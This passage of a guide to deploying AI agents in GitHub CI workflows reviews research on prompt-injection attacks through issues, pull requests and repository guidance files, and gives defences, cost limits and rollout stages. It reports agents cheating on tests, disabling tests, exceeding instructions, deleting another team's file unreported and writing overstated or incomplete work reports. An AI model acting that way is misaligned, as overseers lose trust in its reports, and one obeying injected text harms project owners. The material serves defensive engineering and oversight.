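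In 393 of the 496 confirmed cases, the workflow used a GitHub component that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply, so most were scripts that called a model rather than agents that chose their own steps. The problem also spread through copied templates. GitHub corrected one of its official templates in February 2026, but 93 of the flagged workflows still used the old version.

Wang and colleagues agreed with 496 of the scanner's 519 warnings, a precision of 95.6%. Precision doesn't measure how many vulnerable workflows the scanner missed. To look for those, they sampled 400 warnings that four other tools had given and their scanner had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The other tools gave thousands of warnings, so there are probably more among the ones not sampled. This check also can't find vulnerabilities that all five tools miss.

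The collection is also incomplete and out of date. It covers only workflows that directly use one of the AI components on the researchers' list. Anthropic's Claude Code component appeared in 5,212 of them, but by September 2026 a GitHub search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned it (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, *GitInject*, 2026).

However, some of the 496 may matter little. The researchers judged them by reading the workflows, not by attacking live projects, and an attack that looks possible can fail because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. They gave priority to 187 of the 343 new cases, those in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful run. The other 156 were apparently in projects that hardly anyone uses. The 496 are the confirmed cases, and the total is unknown.

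### What defences blocked in live tests

Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents from four suppliers as they ran real workflows in temporary repositories. Each supplier's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. They then tried several defences, counting how many of nine pull-request attacks still worked and how many of five ordinary reviews the agent could still do.

| Defence | Ordinary reviews still possible (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
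|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the access token with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the downloaded code | 4 | 3 |
| All three of the above | 4 | 2 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four of the above | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

With so few reviews and attacks, the differences are only a rough guide. But leaving out the saved token had no downside and takes a one-line change, so every team should do it.

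Removing Markdown files helps because coding agents take guidance from certain files in a repository, and a pull request can include its own versions of them. The agent then treats part of the change under review as instructions from the project's owners. A builder who labels the event's text as untrusted could easily miss this, since the files arrive with the code. Loading guidance only from the main branch would probably be better, because the agent could still review changes to the documentation.

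### Keep outsiders from starting privileged runs

The strongest defence is a rule about who may start the agent, because an agent that never starts can't follow a stranger's instructions. Of the 1,033 AI-related components that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offered explicit control over who could call them. Among the ten most used, only Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex components did.

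Of 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach something harmful, 362 had an effective check on who could start them. The component supplied a check in 335 workflows, while the project had written its own in only 56 (some had both). Safe defaults evidently protect far more projects than advice does, but only when projects keep them. OpenAI's own issue-labelling workflow for Codex, for example, let any user start it.

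GitHub Agentic Workflows have fairly strict defaults. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or higher can start a run through an issue or pull request. The system also ignores pull requests from forks, which are copies of the repository that outsiders control. The setting `roles: all` lets anyone start a workflow, but GitHub marks it as high risk in public repositories.

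These checks don't apply to schedules. A nightly agent that summarises new issues can't be started by strangers, but it still reads issues they wrote. A project therefore also needs a rule about whose text the agent may see. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that hides content below a chosen level of trust. The trust level depends on the content's standing in the project, not its wording, so rephrasing an attack doesn't get it through.

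For a public project that wants help from strangers, this defence has the most serious drawbacks. Newcomers write many of the bug reports that most need sorting, and by default the agent ignores those reports. Projects usually compromise by having a maintainer read an issue and add a label that starts the agent. But this makes the run human-prompted, and the project loses the speed that the trigger was meant to provide. The protection also depends on how carefully the maintainer reads. Isbarov and colleagues point out that approving a malicious contribution exposes the agent to it just as before.

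### Separate reading from authority

An agent that strangers can start should be kept separate from anything an attacker would want to use. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the containers, firewalls and staged writes described earlier provide much of this separation. The release process needs to be separate too, so a job that publishes software shouldn't reuse files that the triage job could have changed.

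Limits on an agent's authority should also cover what it can read. *GitLost*, written by Levi for the security vendor Noma, reports that an outsider could use a public issue to get an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to reveal data from an organization's private repositories. An agent that responds to the public should therefore be able to read only public data.

Taking away the agent's power to act doesn't protect its judgment. In the live tests, all nine attacks still worked when the agent could only advise. Four of them were meant to corrupt the review itself, for example by getting the agent to overlook a security flaw in the proposed code. A busy maintainer who trusts the review may then merge the flawed code. Restricting the agent's tools also doesn't stop an outsider from starting repeated runs to increase the project's bill, so public triggers need a spending limit.

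A project can also divide the work between two agents. One reads the issue, has no access to anything else, and fills in a short form with the affected component, the version number and whether the report includes steps to reproduce the fault. The other has access to the code but sees only the form. This loses detail, because the agent that could repair the bug never reads the description of it. The project can sort a stranger's report quickly, but a maintainer has to read the report before the repair starts.

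### Treat the agent's output as untrusted data

Once an agent has read a stranger's text, anything it writes deserves no more trust than that text. Code that handles the agent's output should accept only the values it expects, such as labels from a fixed list, and reject the rest. Scripts should not insert the model's reply directly into a command.

Checking only part of a model's output can leave the rest open to manipulation. In an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent, a model chose labels for a batch of issues and a script applied them. The script checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so text in one issue could change the labels on an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues reported the fault and Google fixed it, but by then more than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant.

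The same caution applies when another agent reads the output. If a triage agent quotes a stranger's issue in a comment and a coding agent later acts on that comment, the stranger's words have reached the coding agent through an account it may trust.

This defence suits public projects because strangers still get a response. It works best for outputs that code can check completely. If the agent may post comments, an attacker may be able to get bad advice or a harmful link published under the project's name, because free text can't be checked against a list of permitted values. GitHub argues that an agent can safely read unapproved content if its settings don't let it open pull requests or close issues, but those limits don't prevent harmful comments. A project that wants friendly replies to newcomers has to accept some of that risk or have a person approve each reply.

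The labelling agent described earlier could reasonably run for anyone, provided its three permitted labels don't start other workflows. The worst likely result is then a wrong label and the money spent on the run. The agent that repairs invoicing tests should start only for people the team trusts.

### Filter the text last

Filters try to remove or neutralise dangerous text before the agent reads it. GitHub provides a cleaned copy of the event text, which removes control characters, limits the length and keeps only secure links to trusted domains. It also disables mentions, so the text can't notify people or set off other bots. These steps help against particular tricks, but none of them stops a request written in plain English.

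Telling the agent to ignore hidden instructions is weaker still. Wang and colleagues didn't count such warnings as a defence, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack and has to decide which to follow. So the low share of instruction files that mention prompt injection (9.4% in the sample by Khelifi and colleagues) is less worrying than it first appears.

Wang and colleagues also advise giving the agent only the issue number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the agent's standing instructions, but the agent still reads that text. GitHub acknowledges that text fetched this way can manipulate the model.

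Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models, and six of them resisted every attempt to steal credentials or corrupt a review through the text of an issue or pull request. Only two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, also resisted attacks through guidance files, though models released since then may do better. However, the researchers ran each attack only five times. An attack that fails all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%, and a real attacker can try far more often.

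Filters cost a public project little money, but they can interfere with honest reports. A bug report may need a link to an unfamiliar site where the fault appears, and a report about a security flaw may contain the kind of text a filter is meant to catch.

A project should test its defences in a temporary copy of the repository, with the real workflow and permissions but worthless credentials. Simulated tests can miss most of the attacks that work in practice. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three widely used simulators. Of 14 routes that worked in live attacks, the best simulator identified four and the other two none, largely because the simulators didn't reproduce the files and credentials that a real GitHub job leaves within the agent's reach.

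## Checking the output and bringing in a person

An agent can do a job badly and report that it went well, even if nobody has attacked it. After a triggered run, that report may be the only thing anyone reads, so the team needs checks that don't depend on it.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Agents sometimes cheat, meaning that they satisfy a check without doing the work or do something the task forbids. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free space in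 a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough to find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

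A report can also be wrong without any cheating. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Some of these claims were minor, so this doesn't mean that 37% of the work failed. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after developers challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone.

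These claims often appear beside real work, so they can look convincing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. Another agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version.

Reports leave things out too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record of the agent's work but only 52.0% from the agent's reports. One agent had found that its change could cause a server error for some users after a password change, but left this out of its reports.

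### Four checks, in order of reliability

Code can reproduce a fault, run tests and compare a change with its permitted scope in the same way every time. A model's assessment is less dependable, so it should be the last check.

An agent should **reproduce the fault** before it writes a fix, as Ramp's agent does in its sandbox. For the nightly test, a script would run the failing test on the unchanged code, confirm that it gives the error in the log, then run it again with the repair in place. Only the repair differs between the two runs, so it would explain a pass. If the fault won't reproduce, perhaps because it needs live traffic, nobody can show that a repair works, and the agent should post a diagnosis instead.

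A bad repair can still pass its test. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied a repair agent at Google on 50 faults that automatic tools had caught, such as memory errors. Each fault had a test that reproduced it, but only about half of the patches that passed were correct when the researchers compared them with the real fix. They suggest that a bad patch might pass by, for example, stopping two parts of a program from corrupting the same data by making one wait too long for the other.

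**Running builds and existing tests** shows whether the repair broke something else, but is weaker evidence that it fixed the fault. On 174 bugs reported by Google employees, patches from an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed the bug 11% of the time. Removing patches that broke the build or closely related tests raised the rate only to 14%. Current models would do better, but a patch that does nothing useful can still pass every existing test.

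Tests that an agent writes for its own repair are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can repeat the agent's mistakes. An agent that wrongly believes prices round down can write code that rounds down and a test that expects the same result. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 28.5% of 249 failed submissions, the code and the agent's own reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of missing a requirement. A second agent can write the tests instead, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this helps only if the second agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation by reading its code or explanation.

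The agent's instructions shouldn't present passing tests as the goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents also copied cheats from a shared record of their teammates' work, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A team whose agents read notes or pull requests from earlier runs should therefore remove rejected cheats from that material.

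The checks also need to be tested. *Veritas* (2026) audited the fixed programs that grade 82 tasks in one benchmark and found that 27 accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Before relying on a check, a team can run it on one repair known to be good and one known to be bad.

**A scope check compares the change with what the agent was permitted to change.** The folder and file limits described earlier do part of this. A script can also count the tests that run before and after the change, because an agent can disable an inconvenient test without editing the test's file. A change within scope can still be useless, so this check doesn't replace reproducing the fault.

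**A second model can review the output.** It can notice problems that no script looks for, such as a repair that hides an error message instead of removing its cause. But *Built on Broken Assumptions* found no reliable reviewer among the models it tested. Lenient models accepted most wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. In another benchmark that *Veritas* audited, a model judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

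Models seem to check reports better when given a specific assignment. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check reports against the agents' records. It caught 59.71% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 86.98%, with fewer false alarms, when it checked each claim against known types of error.

### Spotify's checks and its model judge

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company combines such checks for agents that change thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify worries most about pull requests that pass CI but do the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot them among so many changes.

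The agent has one general tool for verifying its work, and Spotify's software chooses the checks that fit the component. For example, if the software finds the configuration file for Maven, a build system for Java, it runs the Maven checks. The checks cover formatting, building and testing. They return a short success message or only the relevant errors, so the agent doesn't have to search through pages of output. The agent can call the tool as it works. The software runs all the relevant checks again before it opens a pull request, and doesn't open one if any check fails.

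After these checks, a model judge compares the change with the original prompt. Spotify added it because some agents went beyond their instructions, such as by reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those, leaving about one session in eight with an unresolved veto.

The judge intervenes often, but these rates don't measure whether it is right. Spotify had not yet evaluated it, so some vetoes may have blocked good changes, and some agents may have "recovered" by removing useful work. Reading 50 vetoed changes and 50 approved ones would give a first estimate of how often the judge blocks good changes and approves bad ones.

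### LaunchDarkly's three agents

LaunchDarkly has a model do its review earlier, before anyone has written code. Salem describes three agents running in Cursor that handle the work from an alert to an open pull request. They pass work to each other through tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program.

1. The triage agent receives an alert from Datadog or from Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software. It reads the monitor's definition, the logs and the state of the release, and posts a summary in the alert's Slack thread. If it has medium or high confidence that the problem is real and needs action, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
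2. The new ticket starts the validation agent, which checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the problem to a person. Approval moves the ticket to "Ready For Development".
3. That move starts the implementation agent, which makes the planned change and opens a pull request linked to the ticket. It looks up who is on call and requests that engineer's review.

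Triage and validation use a heavier reasoning model, while implementation uses a cheaper, faster one because the difficult decisions are already in the plan.

The first design often failed when one agent handed work to the next. The triage agent posted its findings in Slack and added an emoji that was supposed to start the next agent. The trigger worked when Salem added the emoji by hand, but not reliably when an agent did. When it didn't fire, the work stopped, with no ticket to show how far it had got and nothing to retry. Salem also considered dividing the steps among different products, but each had its own triggers and lacked something another step needed. With Jira, a failed step leaves a ticket in a known state. The drawback is that the trigger logic is split between Jira's settings and Cursor's.

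Connecting the agents to their tools was another obstacle. An agent that worked well on an engineer's computer could do nothing in the cloud until Salem had built and authorised separate connections. A real person had to authorise the GitHub connection, so the pull requests appear under that person's name. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so somebody else has to review them when that engineer is on call.

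To avoid repeating work, all three agents look for an existing ticket or pull request for the same fault. They escalate a fault that came back after a fix went live, but leave a ticket closed if someone deliberately declined the work. A ticket that an agent couldn't safely finish goes to a "Waiting" column, with a comment on what a person should verify and do next. If Salem had put such tickets under "Won't Fix", the next alert would have looked like work a person had already declined. Even a real refusal should probably expire, since a harmless fault may become harmful later.

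Salem says that the validator catches overconfident plans but gives no figures for rejected plans or accepted repairs. The design also leaves two gaps for the on-call engineer to cover. The validator reviews the plan but not the code that the third agent writes from it, and when the validator rewrites a plan, it also approves the new version.

### How independent is the validator?

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose triage and validation each miss 20% of faults in a plan. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a fault 4% of the time. If they miss nearly all the same faults, the figure approaches 20% and the validator adds almost nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to come close to this degree of overlap, because they share an architecture and training data.

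Some evidence supports that worry. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which one instance of a model handed work to another. Both instances failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Changing the model weakened the link between their failures, but changing only the vendor didn't. Some of that link would arise in any handover, because the second agent starts from the first one's mistakes.

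In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. The experiment was small and scored automatically.

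Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated its own work no more generously overall than that of other models, although it scored the order of its own tool calls too highly. But even without favouritism, a model checking its own work can overlook something it also missed while doing the work.

What a validator reads may matter as much as which model it uses. At Google, a judge that read the repair agent's whole transcript approved 64% of bad patches. Another version approved 28% after reading the patch, the test results and a description of a correct fix, which a model had written from the bug report and the original code. Cambronero and colleagues changed two things at once, and a stricter threshold nearly closed the gap, but they suspect that a judge shown a finished patch too readily accepts that it worked.

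LaunchDarkly's validator could therefore start with the alert alone, search the logs itself and write down a likely cause before it opens the triage agent's plan. If the two disagreed, the ticket would go to a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which a reviewer starts from the acceptance criteria and tests each claim. A separate check can't help when both agents depend on the same incomplete log. A different kind of evidence, such as a reproduced fault, makes the check more independent than a second reading of the log does.

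### Notify, question or review

Chase's three ways for an agent to involve a person (notify, question and review) suit different situations.

| | Notify | Question | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it fits | Someone should know, but the agent has no authority to act | The agent lacks a fact or a decision | The agent has a proposed action, and a mistake would be costly |
| Nightly test example | The test machine has failed three nights in a row | Which rounding rule does the new contract require? | A draft pull request changes the rounding code |
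| If nobody responds | The problem continues | The job stops | The change stays unmerged |

Teams often send a notification when they need to ask a question or request a review. A message such as "The invoicing test failed and may need attention" lets each reader assume that someone else will deal with it. Questions and reviews should go to a named person. LaunchDarkly, for example, sends them to the engineer on call.

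Chase's team at LangChain first sent all of these through Slack, but requests got lost as unanswered messages piled up. The team then moved to an inbox that lists every request still waiting for a person. LaunchDarkly also posts in Slack but keeps its list in Jira.

In LangChain's guide to human review, the reviewer can approve an action, edit it, reject it with a reason, or answer the agent's question. The software saves the run where it paused, so an engineer can answer hours later. By then someone may have fixed the test by hand, so the code should check that the request still makes sense before the agent continues. If a review times out, the agent should not treat silence as approval, and the safe result is to do nothing or ask someone else.

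### What a useful handover contains

Whoever receives the work needs the evidence, the agent's confidence, what it has already done and how to undo it. For the nightly test, that could look like this:

> The invoicing test failed on commit 8c41f and on three reruns (log attached). It passes on the previous commit. Commit 8c41f changed the rounding rule, and the pricing document supports the old one. Draft pull request 212 restores it, and all the invoicing tests now pass. The payment tests did not run because the sandbox cannot reach the payment service. Confidence is high for the cause and medium for the repair. Nothing is merged. Closing the pull request discards the repair.

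An agent is most likely to leave out the sentence about the payment tests. Yang and colleagues recommend identifying, for each claim of success, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified.

Adding evidence to a report helps more than listing more events. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of something that a report had covered too thinly, the model reading the report answered no more questions correctly. Adding the evidence instead raised its score by about 19 percentage points, though the researchers knew the right answers when they chose that evidence. Reports rewritten from the full record at the same total length scored about 8 points higher than the originals, so some of the improvement requires no extra reading time.

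An agent can label any diagnosis "high" confidence, so the team should test these labels before relying on them, by recording them and later counting how many "high" diagnoses were right. The labels may still help the team decide what to read first. At Google, keeping only the tenth of patches that the judge scored highest for confidence raised the share that fixed the bug from 14% to 29%, even though the scores weren't true probabilities.

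### Review time is limited

Cambronero and colleagues designed their filters to save reviewers' time. Before the agent starts, a model reads the bug report and skips bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix. Afterwards, the judge filters the patches. Without filters, an engineer who read one patch for each of the 174 bugs would find about 20 good repairs, or one in nine. With the strictest filters, only 12 bugs remain and about six of the patches are good, or half. But reviewers would never see roughly 13 good repairs, so a team with plenty of reviewers might prefer a looser filter.

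If an agent doesn't keep to this limit, people learn to ignore its output. In the earlier monthly balance, a useful result saves 30 minutes and each output takes five minutes to read, so if fewer than one output in six is useful, an engineer saves time by reading none of them. People don't do this calculation, but after a few weeks of false alarms they stop reading the outputs and miss the one report that matters.

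A very good agent creates the opposite danger, because after 40 sound pull requests in a row, the reviewer may approve the next one without reading it closely. LangChain advises making approval a single click and keeping extra steps for edits and rejections. That suits a label that anyone can remove, but not a change to invoicing, where the reviewer should at least have to open the evidence before the approve button works. The team can also tell reviewers that it will occasionally add a known bad repair to the queue, with merging blocked, and then count how many they catch.

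The number of outputs should depend on how much people can read. If two engineers can each spare 15 minutes a day and each output takes five minutes to read, the daily limit is six. A limit on open drafts also helps, because unread work can pile up under a daily limit alone. When the agent reaches the limit on open drafts, it should stop opening pull requests and list its remaining findings by severity. Outage reports need a separate route to the on-call engineer, because minor findings could use up the limit just before an outage.

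An agent that finds nothing wrong should post nothing, because daily "all clear" messages train people to skip the channel. But a broken agent also posts nothing, so each run should leave a log entry, and a separate monitor should alert someone when the entries stop. Someone should also review a few of the silent runs each week to see whether the agent has been dismissing real faults.

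## Running, paying for and retiring the agent

An agent that passes these checks still needs someone to pay for it, watch it and correct it as the system around it changes. Many projects remove their agents within a year, sometimes for reasons other than poor performance.

### How long projects keep their agents

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of 196,938 active GitHub repositories and found workflow files that start or configure an AI agent in 6,345 of them, about 3%. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones.

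Most of the 9,265 agent workflows still in place in October 2026 appear to do review or triage. Among workflows that start on issues or comments, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly declare what the access token may do. Without a declaration, the token gets the repository's default permissions, which may be wider than the job needs. The `pull_request_target` trigger needs particular care because it can expose a repository's secrets to an outsider's pull request, yet only 55% of the 327 workflows that use it restrict who can start them. These figures count only what each file declares, so built-in defaults may protect some of the workflows that declare no restrictions.

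An estimated 10% of adopting repositories drop all their detected agent workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. These estimates account for repositories with less than a year of history since adoption. Another 174 repositories removed their workflows on the day they added them.

The 44% isn't a failure rate, because a project also appears to have abandoned its agent if it moves the agent to a shared workflow in another repository or switches to a product such as Copilot automations, which keep their settings elsewhere. A single decision can also affect many repositories. Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud infrastructure, removed Copilot setup files from 33 repositories at once, and 32 repositories for packages in the R programming language stopped on September 13, 2026. Those 65 removals may reflect only two decisions. Pulumi may also still be using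 Copilot, since a setup file only configures it.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. In a manual check, Ogenrwot and colleagues confirmed 98.8% of the matches for GitHub Agentic Workflows but only 81.9% of those for shell commands. They also found agents in 11 of 200 workflows that their software had passed over, so a project that switches to an unrecognised method would count as a removal. A file that stays in place doesn't prove success either, since a triage workflow that runs thousands of times without reaching its agent, like the one Lulla and colleagues found, would count as retained.

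A team can't tell from these figures whether its own agent will be worth keeping. But there is a fair chance the agent will be gone or moved elsewhere in a year, so it makes sense to introduce it gradually and make it easy to remove.

### Four stages, each with a pass mark

A new agent can start by running on past events, then run silently on new ones, then post comments, and finally propose changes. The pass marks below are suggestions for the monthly balance's alert agent, which handles 400 alerts a month.

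| Stage | Evidence to collect | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past alerts | 100 alerts, including the 20 most serious of the past year | The right conclusion on 80; no serious alert dismissed |
| Run silently beside people | 200 new alerts, about two weeks | A conclusion at least as good as the engineer's on 160; half of the unpublished posts useful |
| Post comments | 400 alerts, about a month | Engineers rate half the comments useful and fewer than one in 20 misleading |
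| Propose changes | 30 draft pull requests | Engineers merge 18 and don't have to undo any within a month |

The agent breaks even when just under 30% of its posts are useful, so requiring half to be useful leaves a margin for the harm mistakes cause. Merging 18 of 30 drafts, or 60%, is close to the 64% that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports for agents' bug fixes. Even if the agent catches all 20 serious alerts, it could still miss up to 14% of future ones, so engineers should keep receiving serious alerts directly, whatever the agent concludes.

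Teams can easily make the replay too simple. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton) describes how Datadog tests the agent it sells for investigating incidents. The first test cases contained only data connected to the fault, while a real investigation also turns up unrelated errors and services. When Datadog rebuilt the cases with this noise included, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The company also lost 35% of its cases because the monitoring data for them had expired. A team that may want an agent next year should therefore start saving the data around its alerts now. It should also give the agent the code as it was before the repair, or the agent may find the answer in a later commit.

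Scoring should be strict. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that Google counts an agent's proposed repair as correct only if it names the exact program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll back gets no credit.

Staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows suits the silent stage, but GitHub's *Staged Mode* says that a team's custom jobs have to check for the mode themselves. A custom job that doesn't check will make real changes. Engineers should write down their own conclusions before they see the agent's, or the two will agree too often.

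An agent that fails a stage goes back to the previous one. The team should keep some past alerts in reserve for retesting it, because once someone has corrected its instructions using a set of 100 alerts, the agent will probably do better on those than on new ones.

### What a run costs and who pays

GitHub's *Billing* divides the cost of an Agentic Workflow into compute and model use. The repository's owner pays for compute. When the workflow uses Copilot, the organization pays for the model if it has turned on central billing and the workflow has the right permission. Otherwise the access token's owner pays, so a team that uses an engineer's token draws on that engineer's allowance. When the workflow uses Claude, Codex or Gemini, the provider bills the account that supplied the key.

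Compute is cheap. A first job takes 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether to start the agent, and the agent's own job usually takes one to 15 minutes. Each job also needs about a minute and a half to set up. GitHub rounds each job up to a whole minute and charges $0.006 a minute for a standard two-core Linux machine, but nothing on public repositories.

The price of model use depends mostly on which model the agent runs on. An agent resends its earlier material at every step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed, and providers charge much less for that text. The table uses prices from GitHub's *How model pricing works*, in dollars per million tokens. The example run has 100,000 tokens of new input, 500,000 of reused input and 10,000 of output.

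| Model | New input, stored for reuse | Reused input | Output | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.50 |

### One monthly bill

Suppose the alert agent runs on Sonnet 5.5 in a private repository that has used up its free minutes. Of its 400 runs, eight go wrong and continue until they reach a $2 limit. Every run takes eight billed minutes, and the 160 runs that produce output each take five more for the security check and the write.

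| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runs | 392 × $0.40 | $156.80 |
| Runs that reach the limit | 8 × $2.00 | $16.00 |
| Model check of proposed output | 160 × $0.05 | $8.00 |
| Compute | 4,000 minutes × $0.006 | $24.00 |
| Total | | $204.80 |

That is 51 cents per alert, about half the $1 in the earlier balance. The whole bill is still far less than the $1,333 cost of people's time to read the output. Switching to Haiku 5.5 would cut the bill by about $148, but if the cheaper model produced 18 more useless posts a month, the cost of reading them would cancel the saving.

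The eight bad runs are only 2% of the total, but bad runs can take a much larger share of the money. In a sample bill on GitHub's product page, six triage runs cost $2.57 in all, and 39% of that went to one run that took 44 turns before it reached its limit. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) cites research in which failed attempts cost more than successful ones, partly because agents reread files and repeat failed steps. Trimming what the agent reads can also raise the bill. In one experiment the paper cites, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing material.

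Automatic code review would add to this bill, and the organization pays when a bot requests the review. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review at the middle setting costs an average of $1.50 in model use, so reviewing 40 drafts a month would cost about $60, plus compute.

### Limits, and what happens in a surge

GitHub Agentic Workflows stop a run after $10 of model use by default, and skip new runs of a workflow once it has spent $50 in 24 hours. Both limits are far too high for this agent. At $10 each, the eight bad runs would cost $80 instead of $16.

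A limit can also be too tight. *Can your AI agent be cheaper* (2026) found that token use varied by a factor of about 1.34 between runs with identical instructions, and it cites earlier work that found a factor of 30. GitHub suggests setting the limit at the most expensive recent run, which works if that run wasn't a runaway. Over 400 runs, much of the variation between runs averages out, so the monthly total depends more on how many alerts arrive.

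Suppose a bad release sets off 600 separate alerts in one day. At 40 cents each, the runs would cost $240. The default daily limit would stop the agent after about 125 runs and skip the rest. Unless the skipped alerts then go to a person, the limit will hide the outage. GitHub counts each workflow's usage separately, so the team can put serious alerts in their own workflow to keep minor ones from using up the allowance.

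The daily limit may not apply to these alerts, though. Under GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026), the software skips the check when a person starts the run or when another program starts it through a "repository dispatch", GitHub's route for events from outside systems. The specification assumes that the caller controls its own budget, but a monitoring service usually doesn't. If all 600 runs went wrong and each spent $10, the bill would be $6,000. A team that uses this route should count runs in the program that receives the alerts and have it start no more agents once the count reaches a limit.

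Monthly budgets are a backstop. In an enterprise account, GitHub lets administrators set one for model use across the enterprise, an organization, a cost center or a user, but not for a single repository. Use stops at the limit only if someone turns that option on. If they do, an agent that shares its budget with people could use up the money for their Copilot work. For the alert agent, a daily limit of $20 and an internal monthly limit of $300 would allow for busy days without risking much.

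### Noticing that the agent's behaviour has changed

For each run, the team should record the event, the model, the version of the instructions, the cost, the output and what a person did with that output. The team needs the last item to tell whether the agent is getting worse. They should store the record somewhere permanent, since *GH-AWTrace* notes that GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days.

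A run's official result is a poor measure of the agent's work. In *GH-AWTrace*, 31.7% of the non-empty logs came from runs that GitHub recorded as failures, but the agent didn't cause all of those failures. In one run at dotnet/runtime, the agent had just identified a new, stable test failure when the model provider rejected its credentials. The number of runs can also be misleading. About two-thirds of the downloaded log archives were empty, and in an early sample, nearly all the empty ones came from runs whose jobs GitHub had skipped.

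Unusual token use is a better warning sign. GitHub has an agent that checks its workflows' token records every day and flags any workflow whose use suddenly rises, such as one that usually finishes in four turns but takes 18. In one of GitHub's most expensive workflows, a one-line mistake in the permissions blocked a tool that the workflow's agent needed, so the agent spent 64 turns reading source code to work out what the tool would have reported.

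GitHub acknowledges that token counts can't measure quality. A workflow may become cheaper because it does less, or more expensive because its work has become harder. One GitHub workflow cost 5% more after an attempt to make it more efficient, but the share of its runs that involved large pull requests had also risen, from 39% to 65%.

The team can check quality by replaying the same past alerts every month and before changing the model or the instructions. Datadog learned to do this after it gave its agent the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. The change helped in the cases the company had tested, but it also added irrelevant data that made other investigations worse, and no test failed. Datadog now runs its full set of cases every week. Barton reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the company found within days which kinds of investigation the model improved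 and which it made worse.

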